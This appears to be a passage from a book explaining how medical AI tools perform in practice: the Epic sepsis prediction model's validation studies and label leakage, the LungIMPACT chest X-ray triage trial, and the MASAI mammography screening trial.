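Diabetic retinopathy develops over years, so a patient who reaches an eye clinic a month after screening can usually still benefit. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and a delay of hours matters. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Treatment consists mainly of antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, if 10% of promptly treated patients die, a seven-hour delay would raise the figure to about 13%.

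No single test confirms sepsis, and early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. Doctors who suspect it usually order blood cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood. They also order a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues get too little oxygen.

Hospitals store orders and results in electronic health records, which software can check far more often than a doctor can. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems, which includes the Epic Sepsis Model. The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model recalculated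 every patient's score every 20 minutes and alerted staff when a score reached a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

### An outside test at Michigan

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

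Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined the model's scores for adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays (7%), and with the threshold at 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.63.

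The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Based on the study's figures, the model flagged about 150 patients in an average week. About 19 of them had sepsis, including about four who were getting antibiotics late and so had the most to gain from an alert.

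Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the setup hypothetical and said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

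A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The setup was also close to real use, because Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its alerts. The 183 patients count in Epic's favour, although stored records cannot show whether busy staff would have picked them out from about 6,900 flagged stays.

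Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled independent tests with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the difference in accuracy, reported in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that a model built this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians notice, when they notice them, although clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team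 used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

The model's inputs made this problem worse because they included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. In Brunswik's terms, an antibiotic order is a cue with high ecological validity. Unlike the black door in the rat experiments, it remains a good cue outside the test, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. But an alert based on it only repeats what doctors already suspect.

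Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this period. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, in three ways. First they counted all its scores up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Finally, they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the illness, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

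| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. An alert issued before clinicians acted therefore gave almost no information about whether a patient would develop sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

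Leakage explains only part of the decline, because prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when the record contains less data. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied partly on those orders.

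The following timeline, for an invented patient, shows how a prediction can be correct and still come too late.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A nurse records a fever and a fast pulse | 4 |
| 14:20 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test | 4 |
| 14:40 | The model recalculates with the new orders and sends an alert | 7 |
| 15:10 | Blood results show kidney damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria | 7 |

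A test that counts every score produced before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis would record this alert as a correct prediction with 30 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had ordered treatment 20 minutes before the alert.

Real delays can be much longer. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model in five Colorado hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it reached its threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, possibly in part because the hospitals did not run it in their emergency departments, where many patients with sepsis first arrive.

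Patients can meet the formal criteria for sepsis too late for those criteria to guide treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use to train their models. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would have alerted these clinicians about four hours after they wanted to start treatment.

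### The record system as an instrument

A sepsis model receives only what staff have measured and entered, so it depends on the record system as an eye classifier depends on a camera. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at noon and enters it at one o'clock, the model uses an old reading for an hour. At the Colorado hospitals, nurses had to file the older warning score by hand. The first score appeared a median of ten hours after admission, and for a quarter of patients it took 32 hours or more.

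Epic advises hospitals to disregard its revised sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems studied. Like the ungradable photographs in the eye studies, their cases do not appear in the accuracy figures. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the threshold chosen to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

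The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Reaching 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had tuned the model to its own records. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that the first version also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is a form of distribution shift, and a hospital can detect it only by testing the model on its own patients.

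The reference standard also depends on the record. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, the CDC's definition gave 3,881, and one based on Medicare's quality rules gave 2,366. The revised model's scores were identical each time, but its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the CDC's definition and 0.94 under the Medicare-based one.

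Sepsis-3 also counts patients as having sepsis only if a clinician eventually ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, tests based on Sepsis-3 count the patient as healthy, so an alert is scored as a false alarm even though these are the patients it could help most.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum, is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and can be retrained by hospitals on their own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

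Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic reported similar figures for the revised model, 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model typically crossed its threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site. The revised model did much better on the test that the first version failed.

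The four health systems were already using the revised model's alerts, which could have inflated the results. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert then looks correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the sites switched to the revised model, and all four had already been using the old model's alerts.

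Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model in the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, and they conclude that the model still performed well before clinicians recognised sepsis. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. This exception is important because lactate was the first of the warning orders in 47% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

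Easy cases also raised the overall AUROC of 0.89 considerably. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis by this definition. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, so on the wards the model would be worse at telling who has sepsis than the overall figure suggests.

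Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a still larger gap between two ways of evaluating the same model. They studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version of the model that had not been retrained locally. The usual method, which takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for other patients, gave an AUROC of 0.86.

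The researchers then checked, for each hour of a stay starting two hours after admission, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62. The usual method ignores false alarms about septic patients long before onset. Most patients without sepsis also left within hours, so the model had little time to raise false alarms about them. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the first two hours, when scores were often high and much of the sepsis began. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using models trained on local data, and got better results, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next 8 or 12 hours.

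### What staff do with the alerts

Even the revised model produces mostly false alarms. In the four-system study, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged at 60% sensitivity had sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. That is about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would develop sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable target. At Mass General Brigham, the revised model did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

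Individual alerts are even less reliable, because the software can flag the same patient many times. Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis found 24 false alerts for every true one. Many clinicians and researchers worry that this causes alert fatigue, in which staff start dismissing alerts without investigating them. The accuracy studies count false alarms but do not measure alert fatigue directly, and staff reactions could not be observed in the silent tests.

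Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. This reduces interruptions, but it can also suppress a correct alert that follows a false one. If a false alarm at 8 a.m. silences alerts about a patient for eight hours, and the patient begins to deteriorate at noon, no new alert can sound until 4 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

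The best figures on whether staff respond come from SCREEN, a large trial in Saudi Arabia summarised by Critical Care Reviews. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. But within 12 hours, only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test and 14% received fluids, compared with 10% and 7% on wards where the alerts were hidden. Not taking these steps was probably right for many patients, because they did not have sepsis.

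### Evidence on deaths

Studies of two other American systems in use have reported lower mortality. With the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. After the University of California San Diego introduced its deep learning model, COMPOSER, mortality there was 17% lower than expected without it.

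Neither study assigned patients at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the TREWS study at serious risk of bias because clinicians' promptness is not random. All the patients in the comparison had alerts, and those who got a quick response may have differed from the others in other ways.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that responding quickly makes no difference to survival. On well-staffed shifts, clinicians confirm 80% of alerts within three hours and 8% of patients die. On understaffed shifts, they confirm 40% in that time and 12% die. With equal numbers of patients on each type of shift, mortality is 9.3% after a quick response and 11% after a slow one. In this example, staffing alone produces a relative reduction of 15%, close to the TREWS result. The TREWS researchers adjusted for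 differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

The COMPOSER study compared periods before and after the model's introduction. It estimated what mortality would have been without the model, adjusting for the mix and number of patients, the season and the long-term trend. This is better evidence about the effect of installing a system, but any other changes the hospitals made at the same time could have contributed to the result.

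Before-and-after studies can also mislead if staff start to recognise milder cases. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about a study of Epic's first model, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the model was introduced. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases and 15 deaths. If greater awareness leads staff to record 20 more mild cases, one of them fatal, mortality falls from 15% to 13.3% even though no deaths have been prevented.

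Randomised trials give firmer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. In a trial of Epic's first model in an emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues sent alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. This seems to conflict with the finding that the model could not predict sepsis before clinicians acted, but an alert may still speed up antibiotics after a doctor suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. In a trial in Thailand, a different machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition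 and Intervention*.

Faster care has not clearly led to fewer deaths. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of pages alerting clinicians to patients at risk of missing recommended treatment. The pages raised the share of patients with a full set of recommended orders from 21.1% to 29.6%, but mortality was 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without. The main analysis covered only 1,377 patients, so the pages could have lowered or raised mortality by nearly three percentage points.

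The SCREEN trial (Arabi et al., 2025) was large enough to look for a smaller effect. It used a simple rule instead of a learned model. The software sent an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. All wards began with the alerts hidden, and groups of wards made them visible in random order. Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden alerts. After adjustment for the time period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

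The adjustment is reasonable, because visible alerts were more common later in the trial, which ran through the pandemic. Patients on wards with visible alerts were about twice as likely to have Covid-19 on admission. But the apparent benefit depends entirely on whether the statistical model correctly accounted for such changes. In the adjusted results, patients on these wards were also more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

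## Chest X-ray sorting and mammogram reading: two randomised trials

SCREEN compared hospital wards that showed sepsis alerts with wards that hid them. Two large cancer trials made the same kind of comparison for classifiers that read medical images. LungIMPACT, in England, tested whether patients got a lung cancer diagnosis sooner if radiologists looked first at the chest X-rays a classifier had flagged as suspicious. Patients waited about as long as before. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, used a classifier to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. The radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading.

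### Sorting chest X-rays in England

A patient with symptoms that might mean lung cancer usually has a chest X-ray first. England's health service takes over eight million chest X-rays a year, and most are normal, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. A radiologist, or a radiographer with extra training, writes a report on each one. If the X-ray looks suspicious, the patient needs a much more detailed CT scan and then appointments with specialists. Under national guidance, the CT scan should follow within 72 hours, and ideally on the same day. Nearly three quarters of lung cancer patients are diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, when the disease is advanced, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023).

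LungIMPACT used qXR, a classifier from Qure.ai that flags X-rays with suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. On randomly chosen weekdays, flagged X-rays went to the front of the queue for immediate reporting. On the other days, radiologists worked through the queue as usual. On all days, radiologists could see qXR's findings on every X-ray they reported. The trial therefore tested the order of reading and did not compare reading with AI to reading without it.

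*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts. The table combines its results with figures from the trial team's statement, published by University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026), which led the trial.

| Median time from X-ray to | Flagged X-rays first | Usual order |
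|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Fast-tracked CT scan for suspected cancer | 6 days | 7 days |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

None of the differences after the report was statistically significant, and the stage at diagnosis was also similar. The median CT scan came later than the median diagnosis, probably because the CT figure covers all 13,347 scans that followed the X-rays, while only 558 patients had lung cancer. Most of the scans were therefore for people who turned out not to have it, and many of those scans were probably not urgent.

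### Why 13 hours made no difference

Reporting an X-ray 13 hours sooner shortens a 46-day wait by 1.2%. Even an instant report would save only about 47 hours, or 4%. Medians for separate stages don't add up exactly, and flagged X-rays may have gained more than 13 hours. But about 44 of the 46 days came after the report, so a typical patient could not have gained much more than two days.

A small time saving can also be lost at a later step. Suppose a CT department can scan ten of these patients a day and has a backlog of 100, so a new patient waits ten days. If every report arrives 13 hours sooner, every patient joins the queue 13 hours sooner. But the scanner still handles ten people a day, so each patient waits 13 hours longer and is scanned at the same time as before. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next".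 The steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting where specialists discuss the case.

The trial could not have detected an effect as small as 13 hours, or 1.2%, on the time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or from about eight days shorter to seven days longer on a wait of 46 days. By a rough calculation, a trial would need 400 times as many cancer patients to detect a 1.2% change reliably. The estimate for time to CT is more precise, because many more people had a scan, and it rules out a reduction of more than about 7%. The results are consistent with a reduction of half a day, but that would hardly matter to patients.

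Woznitza presented interim results from 68,647 X-rays at a radiology conference in late 2024. Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported that they showed a significant reduction in the median time to CT, from 32 days to 27, but the difference had disappeared in the final analysis. Carey gives the reduction as 27%, though the medians differ by only 16%.

One possible reason is that the interim analysis missed the longest waits, as early analyses of waiting times tend to do. It covered 2,750 CT scans, about one for every 25 X-rays, whereas the final analysis covered about one for every seven, so the scans it missed greatly outnumbered those it included. All the interim waits were also shorter, with a median time to diagnosis of 30 days without prioritisation and 33.5 days with it. Patients with long waits had probably not yet had their scans or diagnoses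 when the team compiled the interim figures.

### When the AI and the radiologist disagreed

In LungIMPACT, qXR and the radiology report disagreed about whether the X-ray was normal in 28,261 cases (30.3%). Expert reviewers found something that called for action in 6,750 of these (23.9%), or 7% of all the X-rays in the trial.

The 6,750 findings are disagreements between qXR and the report. They include cases in which either one was right, so the total does not measure the accuracy of either. They are not all missed cancers, since only 558 patients in the whole trial had lung cancer. Most of the disagreements needed no action, but a department that reviewed them all would have to look again at nearly a third of its X-rays.

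The evidence from the cancer patients is clearer. Their median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both qXR and the radiologist judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both judged it normal. Many of these longer waits were unavoidable however well the X-ray was read, because chest X-rays reveal only about four in five lung cancers. Blurred photographs of the retina limit their readers in the same way.

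According to UCLH, qXR raised a flag for 53 of the cancer patients, but the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. The radiologists had qXR's findings available when they wrote those reports. These 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis.

A rough calculation suggests that these 53 patients had more to gain from earlier diagnosis than all 558 cancer patients had from faster reporting. Diagnosing each of the 53 after 38 days instead of 106 would have saved about 3,600 days in total, while saving 13 hours for each of the 558 would have saved about 300 days. The first figure is probably too high, because the overlooked cancers may have been fainter and harder to confirm. Acting on more of qXR's flags would also have meant more CT scans for people without cancer. Still, a classifier may do more good in this pathway by changing what a report concludes than by speeding it up.

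### Did the trial test the classifier or the hospitals?

One objection to drawing lessons about AI from LungIMPACT is that it tested a hospital pathway, not a classifier. Even a perfect classifier might have produced the same result, since patients would still have joined the same queue for a CT scan. Both groups had qXR, so the trial cannot show whether it helps radiologists find more cancers.

The trial also departed from its original plan. Under the registry entry, patients would wait in the department while staff checked a flagged X-ray, then have a CT scan the same day "if possible". But only 172 same-day CT scans followed the 93,326 X-rays, and only 477 scans took place within the recommended 72 hours.

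Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues interviewed staff at the five sites for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (2026) and found two reasons to expect little benefit from the AI. One site already had enough staff to offer same-day CT scans to patients with abnormal X-rays, so the AI had little delay to remove. Another had no spare CT appointments. A radiologist there compared the problem to squeezing a balloon, because scanning these patients sooner would delay others.

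An earlier trial suggests what might happen if hospitals changed the next step too. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, which involved no AI and took place at one London hospital. In randomly chosen sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone with a suspicious result. In the other sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

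In radioX, the median time to a report fell only from one hour to less than an hour. In LungIMPACT, reports arrived after 34 hours instead of 47, but the time to diagnosis barely changed. The important difference seems to be that the radioX result came while the patient was still in the building and a scanner was available. After 34 or 47 hours, the patient has gone home and someone has to arrange another visit.

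RadioX had only 49 patients with lung cancer, so its estimate is imprecise. Few hospitals may be able to match its same-day scans. A neighbouring hospital with the usual arrangements also had a median of 63 days, so the comparison group is less likely to have been unusually slow.

The objection is therefore right about what can be learned from LungIMPACT about qXR's accuracy. But the result still matters to a hospital considering buying the software to speed up diagnosis, because that hospital would probably install it in a similar pathway. The researchers concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder these X-rays in the English system as it stands. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, they suggested that a person should immediately review any abnormality the AI flags and, if it is confirmed, start further tests. That would resemble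 radioX with a classifier used to choose whose X-ray to check first, and it would need the same spare CT capacity.

LungIMPACT has other limits. The researchers had planned to include eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays. They also excluded 4,405 X-rays because of problems with data compliance or randomisation. The trial tested one product on X-rays requested by family doctors, so its results may not apply to emergency departments, where a radiologist's report can lead to treatment within minutes.

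### Older software for reading mammograms

An earlier generation of breast-screening classifiers, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998 after promising results on test sets of mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, up from less than 5% of all American screening mammograms in 2001.

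The early results in clinics were poor. At seven American facilities that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women screened. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely rose, from 4.15 to 4.20.

Radiologists might have needed time to get used to the software, and many facilities were still using film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed both issues using 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result.

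Early laboratory studies found that CAD often marked the cancers on selected mammograms. But a mark helps only if the radiologist would otherwise have missed the cancer and then acts on it. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic assumption, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists would have to dismiss all the false marks and still act on the one that mattered, much as hospital staff must find the true sepsis alerts among the false ones.

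CAD may also have made some radiologists less attentive to areas it did not mark. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The mammograms were not assigned to CAD at random, so differences between the facilities could also explain part of the gap.

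### How the Swedish trial used AI

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to research cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). But double reading takes a great deal of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

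MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to standard double reading without AI or to a new procedure based on a classifier called Transpara.

1. Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
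2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious spots.
4. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, but they had instructions to recall the 1% with the highest risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

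The radiologists knew which group they were reading, so before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women. They had decided they might stop the trial if the detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, in case single reading missed too many. The rate with AI was 6.1 per 1,000. The table shows these cancers by risk score.

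| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

In ordinary double reading, the second radiologist read almost 200 women's mammograms for each cancer that screening found. With the AI, the second radiologist read only mammograms with a score of 10, and screening found cancer in one in 14 of those women. Most of the work that the trial removed was second readings of mammograms very unlikely to show cancer.

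The scores may also have improved the radiologists' judgement. The designers expected radiologists to be slower to recall a woman over a doubtful spot if they knew her image was low-risk, and to look harder if they knew it was high-risk. This amounts to telling radiologists how common cancer is in each risk group, so that the same ambiguous shadow leads to different decisions. Showing the scores could have made radiologists trust the software too much, but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both trial groups.

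Poor images caused little trouble, unlike in the Thai eye clinics. Transpara could not score 0.8% of examinations, and those received the standard reading instead. All the mammograms came from one type of machine, which probably helped.

### More cancers found at screening

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection results for all the women in the trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the standard group. Subtracting the cancers leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without, so radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms.

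The radiologists using AI also did 44.2% fewer readings than those working without it, 61,248 compared with 109,692, or about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1. The trial did not measure the time this saved. For the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

Finding more cancers can harm some women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and surgery for them is unnecessary. This is called overdiagnosis. The risk is greatest with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. The older CAD software also led to more in situ diagnoses, without a matching rise in invasive ones.

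In MASAI, however, invasive cancers also rose, from 217 to 270, accounting for 53 of the 76 extra cancers. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more in situ cancers of the lowest grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous, than the control group, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the results as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible, but a count of cancers found at screening is not enough to confirm it.

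### Cancers that appeared between screenings

A better test is whether doctors diagnose fewer cancers after a normal screening result. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of these interval cancers, found before the next scheduled screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and they include some that a single radiologist might have missed among the women with low scores.

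In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases), a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

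The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning its main aim was to check that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The new procedure passed because the upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, was just below that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but passing this test does not establish a reduction. Large and aggressive interval cancers were also less common in the AI group, but the researchers present these counts only as a description.

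Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Each sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Almost all of the improvement comes from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, and chance does not easily explain a gap of 65. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier diagnosis may be valuable for those women. Others may have been cancers that would never have caused harm.

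If all 65 were overdiagnosed, which is very unlikely, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 77%. Later screening rounds can help distinguish the two explanations. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in the next round.

### Why the two trials had different results

In LungIMPACT, radiologists read prioritised X-rays sooner but had the same images and AI findings as on days without prioritisation, so they had little reason to reach different conclusions. In MASAI, the risk score changed how many radiologists read a mammogram and what they knew when deciding whether to recall the woman. MASAI's standard group also had no AI, so the trial could measure the benefit of introducing it, whereas LungIMPACT could measure only the benefit of using it earlier.

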